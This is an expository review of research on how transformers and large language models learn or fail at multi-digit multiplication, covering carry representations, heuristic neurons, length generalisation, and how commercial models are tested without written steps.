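| Network and task | Order of learning (place 0 = units) |
|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 4 × 4, answers only | 0, 1 and 7, then 2; never 3 to 6 |
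| Satariyan and colleagues, 4 × 4, spaces between digits | 0 and 7, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 5 × 1 | 0 and 5 faster than the rest |
| Zhao and colleagues, up to 40 × 1 | 0 early; the rest from the leading digit down |

The likely reason is that the outer digits depend on much less of the input than the middle ones. Deng, Li and colleagues measured this by setting all but a few input digits to zero and counting how often the product still had the right digit in a given place. Two remaining input digits were enough to always get the units digit right, but the middle digits needed many more input digits.

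Zhao and colleagues found another reason by studying the addition of four three-digit numbers. If the numbers are random, a single input digit gives some information about the leading digit of the sum but none about any lower digit. Once a network can compute the carry out of a column, an input digit in that column also gives information about the column's answer digit. Learning one digit therefore makes it possible to learn the next. Their network learned the sum from the leading digit down, even when it had to write the units digit first.

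To test the explanation, they replaced the leading digit of every sum in the training data with a random one. After hundreds of thousands of updates, the network was still wrong about 90% of the time on most of the lower digits, which is no better than guessing. The same happened when they left the sums correct but did not train the network on the leading digit.

Deng, Li and colleagues conclude from the dip in accuracy on the middle digits that language models learn a series of shortcuts rather than the procedure of multiplication. This may be true of the models they trained, but the dip alone does not show it. The successful network of Satariyan and colleagues also learned the outer digits first, and it ended up computing carries. The order in which a network learns the digits shows which ones are easy to learn, but not what method the network will use at the end of training.

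### Training the network on column totals

If the network fails because it never finds the column totals, training it to compute them should help. Bai and colleagues attached linear probes to two heads in the second layer and trained the probes and the network together. The training loss became

loss = loss on the answer digits + λ · average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

where zₖ is a probe's prediction of the column total and λ sets how much the prediction counts. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of 4 × 4 problems right. It learned places 0, 1 and 7 first, then 2, 3, 4 and 6, and finally 5.

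The network received a target for each intermediate result, but no written steps and no extra passes in which to calculate. These targets were enough for it to learn multiplication. Li and colleagues had already found such targets sufficient for adding short lists of numbers modulo 7. The multiplication result is the most direct evidence that training on answers alone fails because it gives too little guidance, not because the network lacks the means to calculate. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because the experimenter has to know in advance which intermediate result the network needs.

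The network trained this way also gathers pairs of digits in its first layer and fetches them in its second. But one of its second-layer heads draws on all the necessary input digits at once. Bai and colleagues did not describe this pattern in the network trained with steps. Two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can therefore calculate differently.

Bai and colleagues attribute the original failure to long-range dependencies. They argue that the middle digits of the answer depend on many input digits that are far apart in the text, and that ordinary training does not find these connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that such dependencies are part of the task. Whether or not they are, ordinary training on answers can succeed with different data, as the results with easy problems showed,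 so an added loss is one of several remedies.

### A carry that works like a dial

In October 2026, Satariyan and colleagues found another remedy, putting a space between the digits. They trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters, starting from random weights, to answer a million 4 × 4 problems directly. They wrote the numbers in the ordinary order, leading digit first, and padded short ones with zeros. Long series of carries are rare in random problems, so they chose the problems to include every number of carries from none to seven.

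The network got 1% of the test problems right when the digits were written together and 89% when a space token separated neighbouring digits. Satariyan and colleagues trained the spaced version three times with different random seeds, and the other two runs reached 80% and 78%. They trained the version without spaces only once, so they cannot say how much its accuracy would vary, but even the worst run with spaces scored 77 points higher.

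They suggest that the spaces help because a transformer predicts each token from the hidden state of the token before it. Without spaces, the hidden state at one digit must both represent that digit and predict the next. A space has no value to represent, so its hidden state can be used for the calculation. But spaces also add positions in which the network can compute, as blank tokens do. To distinguish between these explanations, Satariyan and colleagues propose training with spaces only in the factors or only in the answer.

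Direct multiplication does not require spaces, since Shen and colleagues' network succeeded with padding and reversed products but without separate space tokens.

Satariyan and colleagues then examined the space just before the digit in place 3. They arranged its hidden states from many problems so that similar states lay close together. After the fourth of the six layers, the states formed a ring ordered by the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. Problems without carries, such as 1021 × 1022, occupied only a short arc, while problems with seven carries, such as 5176 × 9739, nearly filled the ring. After the last layer, the states were grouped by the digit the network was about to write and no longer followed the carry.

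This arrangement might have been a by-product that the network does not use, so they tested it by patching. They paired problems with different carries into place 3 but, in nearly all cases, exactly the same column sum. In one test the carry was 10 in the problem that received the patch and 5 in the other. The table shows how often copying the hidden state of this single space produced the digit that the new carry implied:

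| Patch after layer | Answers that followed the copied carry |
|---|---|
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |

Patches after the first two layers had little effect at any position, at most 11%. A patch after the sixth layer always transfers the other problem's answer because nothing later in the network can change it, so this result is not evidence about carries.

They also varied the difference between the two carries. If the new carry is smaller by 3, for example, the digit the network writes should fall by 3, wrapping from 0 to 9 where necessary. For place 3, the digit changed by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases. These figures compare the new digit with the one the network had written before the patch, so the network's ordinary mistakes do not lower them.

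The network seems to assemble the carry into place 4 at the space before the digit in place 5, then pass it on. It writes the digit in place 5 first and needs the same carry for it. When the state at that space was copied after the third and fourth layers, 36% to 39% of the answers followed the copied carry. Copying the state at the space before the digit in place 4 had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then only in 15% of cases. Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the heads that pass the carry on.

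The state copied in the patches might contain the column total, which is what Bai and colleagues looked for, instead of the carry alone. The paired problems had the same column sum, so when their carries differed by 5, their column totals did too. Pairs with different column sums could settle this. The images of the ring come from a single training run, and Satariyan and colleagues studied only one size of network and one size of problem.

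Most of the network's remaining errors were in places 3 and 4, and they were almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. The network also represents the digits 0 to 9 in order on a circle, so a slightly wrong angle would have the same effect. A network that had memorised answers or guessed would not produce off-by-one errors so consistently.

### Rules of thumb in general language models

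Studies of general language models usually use smaller numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including Llama 3 8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems such as 226 − 68. Llama 3 reads every whole number below 1,000 as one token, so it produces the whole answer in a single pass.

Patching experiments identified the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, and probes located where the answer appears. In Llama 3 8B, the answer can be read at the last token from layer 16 onwards. After that point, neurons, the units that make up the feed-forward parts, do most of the computation. Each neuron becomes active for certain inputs and raises or lowers the scores of certain outputs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

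Each of these neurons seems to follow a simple rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules depend on the remainder after division by some number, on a pattern of digits, or on whether the two inputs are equal. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68. But if one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and further rules can raise 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they place between memorising the answers and following a general procedure.

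The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the inputs that activated it overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule covered. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The researchers defined the rules themselves, and they warn that a model may organise numbers in ways that people would not think of.

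The same neurons are active when a problem is written differently. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared problems written in symbols, Python code and words. On 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama 3 8B got 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words. When it solved a problem in code or words but failed in symbols, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected 80% to 85% of the failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same mechanism for all three formats and that this mechanism sometimes receives the wrong activity. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of the copied neurons are in layers where the answer is already readable, so the copying may have transferred a finished answer rather than a step of the calculation.

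### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a much more orderly method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how three models of similar size add two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also examined two of these models. In all three, the hidden state for a number a is close to a combination of a straight line, which represents the number's size, and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number lies at the angle 2πa/T on the circle with period T. For example, 7, 17 and 27 lie at the same point on the circle with period 10.

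A model can then add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 27 + 35, the dial with period 10 starts at 7 and moves forward 5 steps to 2, the last digit of 62. The dial with period 100 moves from 27 to 62. The dials with shorter periods make the result more precise because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them.

To test whether the models use this arrangement, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the line and circles to the hidden states of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and patched in the fitted version instead of the original. For addition, the fitted version had 86% of the effect of patching in the full hidden state. It worked less well for multiplication by 1.5, where it had only 66% of the effect, less than a standard compression of the state into a few numbers.

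In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token, feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 produce the angles of the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. How the middle layers add the angles is still unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

but they could not isolate this calculation in the model.

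### How both descriptions can be true

The same neurons can be described both as a collection of separate rules and as a set of rotating dials. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Accuracy fell from 95% to 24% when they switched these neurons off, but only to 86% when they switched off all the others in the layer.

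Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum at regular intervals. One of them is active when the sum is odd, which looks like a simple rule about remainders. The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, and each group writes to its own circle. For 18 + 4, a group's contributions add up to an arrow that points at the position of 22 on its circle. Researchers find this angle by adding up the group's contributions, whereas examining one neuron at a time shows them only a rule.

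The model also uses these neurons when the question is not about numbers. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying the relevant part of the hidden state from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model then tended to answer 14.

The two descriptions probably overlap only in part. Rules about remainders correspond to positions on a dial and are among the most common that Naganna and colleagues found for addition. Rules about ranges, such as 150 to 180, fit less well, though the line or the circles with long periods could account for some of them. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models could be using rotation alongside other methods, and its effect was weaker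 in Llama than in the other two models.

The rules of thumb also don't contradict the carries that Satariyan and colleagues found. Their network had to generate eight digits one at a time, and it was trained only on multiplication, with many long series of carries. A language model that reads 226 as one token has no separate digits to work through, and training on ordinary text does little to make it learn a systematic carry. Nikankin and colleagues expect that models with one token per digit might work differently.

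Some neurons respond to single digits even when the model's tokens are whole numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to the units digit of a sum and others that respond to its tens digit, similar to features that researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results concern addition. Researchers do not yet know how a general language model multiplies two four-digit numbers internally, when it can do so at all.

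### Multiplying remainders is a different task

Some studies of multiplication in transformers concern modular multiplication, in which the answer is only the remainder after division by a fixed number. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply two numbers from 1 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each number, including the answer, is a single token, so there are no columns or carries. The network trained on 30% of the 12,544 possible problems. It had memorised these after about 500 passes but could not solve the others until between 9,000 and 14,000 passes, when its accuracy on them rose to 100%.

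The network turns multiplication into addition. Because 113 is prime, every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 when divided by 113. To multiply 9 (3²) by 27 (3³), for example, the network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 243 and leaves a remainder of 17. The remainders repeat every 112 powers, so the network can add the exponents as angles on a circle, as language models do when they add small numbers. The network learned this method in about 80% of training runs with different random seeds.

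This shortcut does not work for ordinary multiplication, whose answers do not repeat in a cycle. The mechanism therefore does little to explain how a network could multiply 4821 by 7396, but the way Nguyen found it is relevant to the other studies. Earlier researchers had seen no simple pattern in such networks. When the numbers were sorted by their exponents, 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, whereas none did with the numbers in their usual order. The network that failed to multiply, in which Bai and colleagues report no obvious pattern, may likewise have one that their plots could not reveal.

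## Numbers longer than those seen in training

School multiplication follows the same rules at every length, so someone who can multiply four-digit numbers on paper can also multiply ten-digit numbers by taking more steps. A network that has learned such a procedure should therefore also work on numbers longer than any in its training data, an ability called length generalisation, while one that has learned only regularities of the training range should fail as soon as the numbers get longer. Tests within the training range do not distinguish the two cases well. Both Shen and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tested their networks only on sizes that had appeared in training.

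Failure on longer numbers is harder to interpret than success. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so most transformers use position codes, which mark each token's place in the text. If no training text is longer than 30 tokens, the network has not been trained on the code for position 31, so it may be unable to find a column's digits even if it can add them up.

### GPT-3 outside its training range

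The best-known test of this kind is in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Without special training, ChatGPT got 55% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59%. The paper found similar results on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without taking two adjacent numbers.

To measure difficulty, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows from the values that go into an operation to its result. For 7 × 49, arrows lead from 7 and 9 to 63, and from 63 to the digit 3 and the carry 6. Others lead from 7 and 4 to 28, from 28 and the carry to 34, and from 34 to its two digits. The last arrows join the three digits into 343. The depth of a graph is the number of operations in its longest chain, which is five here. The width, defined as the most common distance between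 a value and the nearest input digit, is meant to capture how many intermediate results the solver has to keep at once. They also use a simpler measure, average parallelism, which is the number of values divided by the depth, or 11/5 = 2.2 for 7 × 49. Accuracy fell as average parallelism rose.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on multiplication alone. The data contained every product in eight sizes up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits, about 1.8 million in all. They held back a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing. Answering directly, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of these sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened when they divided the problems by graph depth or width instead of by number of digits.

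Training GPT-3 on written steps did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers. The training problems went up to 3-digit by 2-digit multiplication, and accuracy within that range was between 92% and 100%, according to a blog post by Gallagher (2024), also called *Faith and Fate*. The steps were full English sentences, about 250 tokens per problem, that spelled out each digit product and carry. But the last step added all the rows of partial products at once. A 4-digit by 4-digit problem has four rows, more than any training problem, so GPT-3 had to do a larger addition in one step than any in its training.

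Dziri and colleagues also tried much longer training, since some networks, like Nguyen's, begin to solve new problems only long after they have memorised the training data. They trained GPT-3 for 420,000 updates on direct answers, which cost $50,000, and for 30,000 updates on written steps, which cost $40,000. Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems. This is not very surprising, because networks like Nguyen's improve late on new problems from the same range as the training data, and GPT-3 could already solve those.

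Another possible cause was that GPT-3's tokens can contain several digits. Dziri and colleagues tested this by training GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, from random weights on 90 million products of up to 4 × 4 digits, with one token per digit. It failed even on 3 × 3 problems, which were within its training range. Something else in the training was already going wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether single-digit tokens help with longer numbers. Shen and colleagues' much smaller network learned 5 × 5 multiplication with padding and products written in reverse.

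### Guessing the first and last digits

When the models' answers were wrong, the first and last digits were often still right. Dziri and colleagues explain this by how much a few input digits reveal about each digit of the product. If H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known, then

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

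The value is 0 if X reveals nothing about Y and 1 if X determines it. These are the figures for 5 × 5 problems:

| Known input digits | Digit of the product | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one factor | Last | 0.22 |
| Last digits of both factors | Last | 1.00 |
| First digit of one factor | First | 0.20 |
| First digits of both factors | First | 0.79 |
| Last digits of both factors | Second to last | 0.10 |
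| First digits of both factors | Second | 0.09 |

For the six digits in between, no single input digit or pair of digits gave more than 0.01. The figures hardly change between 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, so a model can guess the outer digits of longer and shorter products in the same way. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 also tended to get the number of trailing zeros right, whether or not they wrote out steps.

This explains the partly correct answers well, but neither it nor the dip in accuracy on the middle digits shows that a model has learned only such guesses.

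### Do models match fragments of solved problems?

Dziri and colleagues also make the stronger claim that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of the calculation to fragments from training, without learning the general rules. In the graph for 7 × 49, the fragment that produces 34 consists of 7 × 9 = 63, the carry 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and the sum 28 + 6. The same fragment occurs in 7 × 149 and 7 × 249. For each value a model wrote, they counted how often the fragment that produces it appeared in the training data. These counts were considerably higher for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

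The comparison is biased in favour of the claim because Dziri and colleagues took the fragments from the calculation the model wrote, including its mistakes. If the model wrote 7 × 9 = 62, neither this step nor anything built on it could match the training data, which contained only correct steps. Wrong answers would therefore have rarer fragments even if the model followed a general procedure and made occasional mistakes. A fairer count would use the fragments of the correct calculation for both right and wrong answers.

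Even then, a correlation would have more than one explanation. A network still learning a general rule will usually be more reliable on cases it has practised often. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could only establish a correlation, because they had no access to GPT-3's internal states. Experiments such as patching carries could show whether a model uses a general mechanism, but nobody outside OpenAI could run them on GPT-3.

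They also sorted the errors in the written steps by type. If a model working on 7 × 49 carries 5 instead of 6, that is a local error, because the inputs were right but the operation was wrong. If it then correctly adds 28 + 5 = 33, the 33 is a propagation error. A restoration error is a correct value that comes from a wrong calculation. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, and almost no values deep in the graph were fully correct. The models could mostly do single steps, but not many in a row without a mistake.

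On 4 × 2 problems, which were outside the training range for written steps, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed a calculation with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorised many products during its original training, but that seems unlikely for most of the 810,000 products of this size. GPT-3 may instead have worked out some answers without relying on its written steps. The figure also depends on how errors were defined, because a value that did not appear in the correct graph counted as wrong even if the model had only organised the calculation differently.

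Finally, they offer a theoretical argument. The chance of getting n independent steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ if each goes wrong with probability ε, as in the earlier estimates for written steps. For steps that build on one another, let c be the largest chance that a wrong intermediate value leads back to a right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)·sₙ₋₁ + c

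and its upper limit for long calculations is c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, this is about 9%. The argument applies to any calculator that makes mistakes at a fixed rate, including a person, so it cannot show that transformers lack a procedure. It also says nothing about how small ε can become, and it assumes that recovery happens only by chance.

Errors do sometimes behave as the formula predicts. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models from 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many mistakes were wrong or missed carries in columns that added up to 9 or 10. These slips were largely independent of one another, so the chance of getting n such columns right was about (1 − p)ⁿ. But in most of their errors, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had shifted one of the numbers by one or more places and so added the wrong digits together.

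### A few long examples

Losing track of decimal places also seems to be a large part of the problem for small networks trained from scratch. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared position codes that number the tokens from the start of the text with relative codes, which give the distance between two tokens. After training on sums of up to five digits, networks that numbered tokens from the start got at most 3% of six-digit sums right. The best network with relative codes got 98% of 15-digit sums right.

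Relative position codes did not enable networks to multiply numbers longer than those seen in training. Jelassi and colleagues trained a network to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three, writing all digits of the answer in a single pass. It was almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers, but got every answer wrong when the first number had six digits. Even when the second number had only one digit, accuracy on six-digit numbers was at most 12%.

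Jelassi and colleagues greatly improved a network's accuracy on long numbers by adding a few long examples to its training data, a method they call priming. With 50 examples of 35-digit by 3-digit multiplication among about 5,000 shorter ones, the network reached almost 100% accuracy at both 5-digit by 3-digit and 35-digit by 3-digit multiplication. It failed with fewer than 25. When they trained the network on short numbers first and long ones afterwards, it needed about 1,000 long examples and lost the ability to multiply short numbers.

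Fifty examples are far too few to teach 35-digit multiplication from nothing, so the network must have reused much of what it had learned from short numbers. What it learned was still tied to particular lengths, since priming with only 35-digit numbers, or only numbers of even length, helped only with numbers of those lengths. Jelassi and colleagues had to include examples of every length, 500 in all, to get above 95% accuracy at every length from 6 to 35. Priming extends the training range with few added examples, but the network still did not multiply numbers of a length it had never seen.

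### Position codes that follow the decimal places

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave the network each digit's decimal place directly, using position codes they called Abacus embeddings. They wrote numbers with the units digit first and restarted the codes at the beginning of each number, so that all units digits share one code, all tens digits the next, and so on. During training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100. A three-digit number might receive the codes 57, 58 and 59, which trains the network on high codes even though the numbers are short.

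With the new position codes, the best networks trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits were 99% accurate on sums of up to 100 digits. For multiplication, McLeish and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 15 digits, using eight times as much computation, and accuracy was almost perfect on sizes within the training range. Gallagher points out that longer products did not improve comparably, and sees this as a difficulty for the fragment-matching theory. If matching fragments were a general limit of transformers, it is not clear why changing the position codes would overcome it for addition.

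The difference between addition and multiplication probably comes from the size of the columns. In addition, columns stay the same size however long the numbers are, but in multiplication the middle columns grow with the length of the factors. A network trained on columns of up to five products has to add six in the middle column of a 6 × 6-digit problem, and the carries are larger too.

Columns stay small when one factor is short. With a two-digit multiplier, each column has at most two products of digits. Position codes have had the most success with this kind of multiplication. According to *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), a related method called position coupling extended multiplication by a two-digit number from 40 digits in training to at least 100. The paper also notes that most studies of multiplication keep the length of one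 factor fixed. Those studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a network can handle columns that keep growing.

### Training on the network's own answers

Written steps avoid large columns, but the network has to keep track of more rows as the numbers grow. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a six-layer transformer that had learned multiplication up to 5 × 5 digits with rows and running sums. In each round, they had it solve problems with one factor a digit longer, added its answers to the training data and trained it again.

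Without any check on the answers, the network got only 13.7% of 6-digit by 6-digit problems right after seven rounds. Wrong answers entered the training data and caused more wrong answers in the next round, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Most of the wrong answers were too short, often because the network had left out some of the steps.

Two filters solved the problem, and neither requires knowing the correct product. The first discarded any answer more than ten tokens shorter than the longest one in its batch. For the second, Lee and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On 5 × 6 problems, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed this filter were correct. Networks with different seeds tend to make different mistakes, so they rarely agree on a wrong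 answer.

With both filters, accuracy was almost perfect at 6 × 6 after seven rounds and at 9 × 9 after 31. A faster schedule, which added several sizes per round, reached 10 × 10 in 19 rounds instead of 41. By then the networks had trained on problems of these sizes, but they had generated all the answers beyond 5 × 5 themselves. This is better evidence than priming that the networks learned a procedure that extends to longer numbers, because in priming the experimenters supplied the long answers.

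Self-improvement depends on the network already getting some slightly longer problems right. Networks trained to answer directly could not do this, so Lee and colleagues found the method infeasible without written steps. They suggest that a network could learn the longer problems with steps and then internalise the steps, but they did not try it.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but the experimenters must know the correct answers. In January 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, compared it with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and 20,000 problems of sizes 4 × 5 and 5 × 4. One set of solutions led straight to the answer. Another included mistakes, corrections and new attempts. The table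 shows accuracy in percent on 100 problems of each size:

| Training | 3 × 3 | 3 × 4 | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 8 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct solutions | 75 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solutions with corrections | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

The two best methods perform equally well up to 3 × 5 but differ at 3 × 6, the first size with a factor longer than any in training. A 3 × 6 problem needs 18 digit products, fewer than the 20 in a 4 × 5 problem, and the answers to both have at most nine digits. The drop from 94% to 49% must therefore come from the unfamiliar length of the factor rather than the amount of calculation.

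Zhao and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning had made the model better at multiplying or better at noticing mistakes. They describe its behaviour with three probabilities: p, that an attempt is right; a, that the model accepts a right answer; and r, that it rejects a wrong one and tries again. The final accuracy is then

p·a / (1 − p·(1 − a) − (1 − p)·r)

After reinforcement learning, first attempts were right about 80% of the time on the easiest problems and less than 20% on the hardest, but the model still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers. With p = 0.2, a = 1 and r = 0.5, the formula gives 33%, close to the 34% measured at 3 × 9. After supervised training on corrections, r fell almost to zero on the longer problems: the model still wrote that it was checking its work but kept the wrong answer.

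Reinforcement learning therefore extended the range mainly through repeated attempts, and the multiplication itself still got much worse as the numbers grew. This result is also a counterexample to Dziri and colleagues' assumption that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck.

### A rule that looks only at neighbouring cells

All these methods keep the transformer and write the problem as a line of text. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, a paper from March 2026, Zichao Wei changed both. Wei wrote the two factors in binary and arranged the products of their digits in a grid, with aᵢ·bⱼ in row i and column j. Empty rows below leave room for carries. The same rule then updates every cell at once, over and over:

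- A value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left. It reaches column 0 in row i + j, the row for its binary place.
- A value in column 0 keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below.

For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the calculation takes three updates:

| Row | Starting grid (columns 0 and 1) | Column 0 after 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
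|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (twos) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (fours) | 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (eights) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Column 0 ends with a 1 and an 8, which add up to 9. Each new value depends only on cells within a 3 × 3 square around it.

Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to learn this rule rather than programming it. The network is a neural cellular automaton, so it computes the next value of every cell from the cell's immediate surroundings. Training used numbers of 2 to 6 bits and took 15 seconds to reach perfect accuracy on single updates. Wei then let the network update the grid until nothing changed. It multiplied every test pair correctly at all lengths up to 4,096 bits, which is 683 times the longest length in training. Products of 4,096-bit numbers have almost 2,500 decimal digits. The tests covered 50 pairs at each of the larger sizes,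 and a 4,096-bit problem took 4,106 updates. All ten training runs with different random seeds succeeded.

Such short training problems were enough because the layout keeps the value in every cell small. Outside column 0, a cell never holds more than a single product, which is 0 or 1. In column 0, a cell receives at most a remainder of 1, a carry of 1 and one arriving product, so its value never exceeds 3. Longer numbers produce more cells and more updates but no larger values. The layout avoids the difficulty transformers have with middle columns, which contain more products as the numbers grow, because the products arrive one at a time.

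### What the set-up supplies

Much of the multiplication is done before this network starts. The grid contains the finished digit products, which in binary need no multiplication table, and each product only has to move diagonally to reach the right row. A second input marks whether each cell's value is even or odd, which is most of what the network needs to find the remainder. After each update, the program rounds all values to whole numbers, so small errors cannot build up. During training, the network received the correct next state of the grid for every example, which is even more guidance than written steps give. The network only had to learn how to move values and pass on carries.

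Wei gave the same grid to five other networks: three transformers with different position codes or none, a Mamba network (which reads its input in sequence) and a simple feed-forward network. According to the paper, all five predicted single updates perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to update the grid repeatedly for numbers longer than those in training. Wei argues that the transformers' attention weights depend on the size of the grid, so a pattern that works on a small grid fails on a larger one.

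The comparison was uneven because the other networks trained for 10,000 updates and the cellular automaton for 30,000, although the automaton needed only about 4,000 to become perfect. More seriously, the feed-forward network receives only one cell at a time. Its input does not include the value about to arrive from the neighbouring cell, so it could not have learned the rule, and its reported perfect score on single updates is hard to explain. A better test would restrict a transformer's attention to neighbouring cells. If the transformer then succeeded, the restriction would be the important factor, not the type of network.

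### Does multiplication require long-range dependence?

Wei uses the result to dispute the view of Bai and colleagues, among others, that transformers fail at multiplication because of long-range dependencies. Wei calls these dependencies a mirage, meaning that the difficulty disappears when the same task has a different layout and a different kind of network, and that the change brings a simpler rule and better results on new lengths. The grid meets both conditions.

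Whether this settles the matter depends on what counts as long-range dependence. In any layout, changing the units digit of one factor can change the leading digit of the product. For example, 3162 × 3162 is 9,998,244, while 3162 × 3163 is 10,001,406. In the grid, this influence travels from cell to cell over many updates, and Wei does not count that as long-range dependence because each update is local. Under this definition, Wei is right that no single operation in multiplication has to connect distant digits, which is also true of the school method.

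But the grid removes the long connections by using more steps, about one per bit. A transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers, so when the numbers are long it has to combine distant digits in a few operations. Long-range dependencies are therefore a real difficulty for the two-layer network that Bai and colleagues studied. Wei agrees and denies only that these dependencies are inherent to multiplication, so the two papers contradict each other less than the word "mirage" suggests.

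The Neural GPU of 2015, which also repeated the same local operations, had already succeeded on numbers far longer than those in training. Kaiser and Sutskever gave it only the two factors and the answer, without a grid of products or correct intermediate states. Only a few of their trained versions succeeded on the longer numbers, whereas all ten of Wei's did. The ready-made grid and supervised updates seem mainly to have made success more reliable.

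## How large language models do on the task

Most of the networks described so far learned little besides arithmetic. The general language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learn it as a small part of their training on text of all kinds. People usually let these models write out steps or run a calculator, but researchers have also tested them without either. Under those conditions, GPT-4 almost never multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly in 2023, but the best models almost always did by July 2026.

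### How to test a commercial model

Researchers can control which tokens their own networks write, but they can only send text to a commercial model and read its reply, so they need other ways to prevent written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* describes a test of 13 models on 1,000 problems of the form "What is 4821 times 7396?". The researchers turned off the setting that lets a model reason before it replies, and told it to give "just the number". Before each problem, they showed it ten solved ones without steps. Where the model's provider allowed it, they also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to continue with the number.

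Some models reason even when told not to. Users cannot write the start of the reply for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so the researchers could only discard replies that contained reasoning. Discarding them can raise the score, because models reason more often on hard problems, which leaves the easier ones. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 on nested expressions, 61% of the replies contained reasoning, and 67% of the remaining replies were correct. In set-ups that kept reasoning below 1%, the model got 57% to 58% correct.

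A company's server could also use a calculator without showing it. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) told the models not to use calculators and saw no sign of one in the reasoning. They still treat commercial models' scores as upper limits because they couldn't check what happened on the server.

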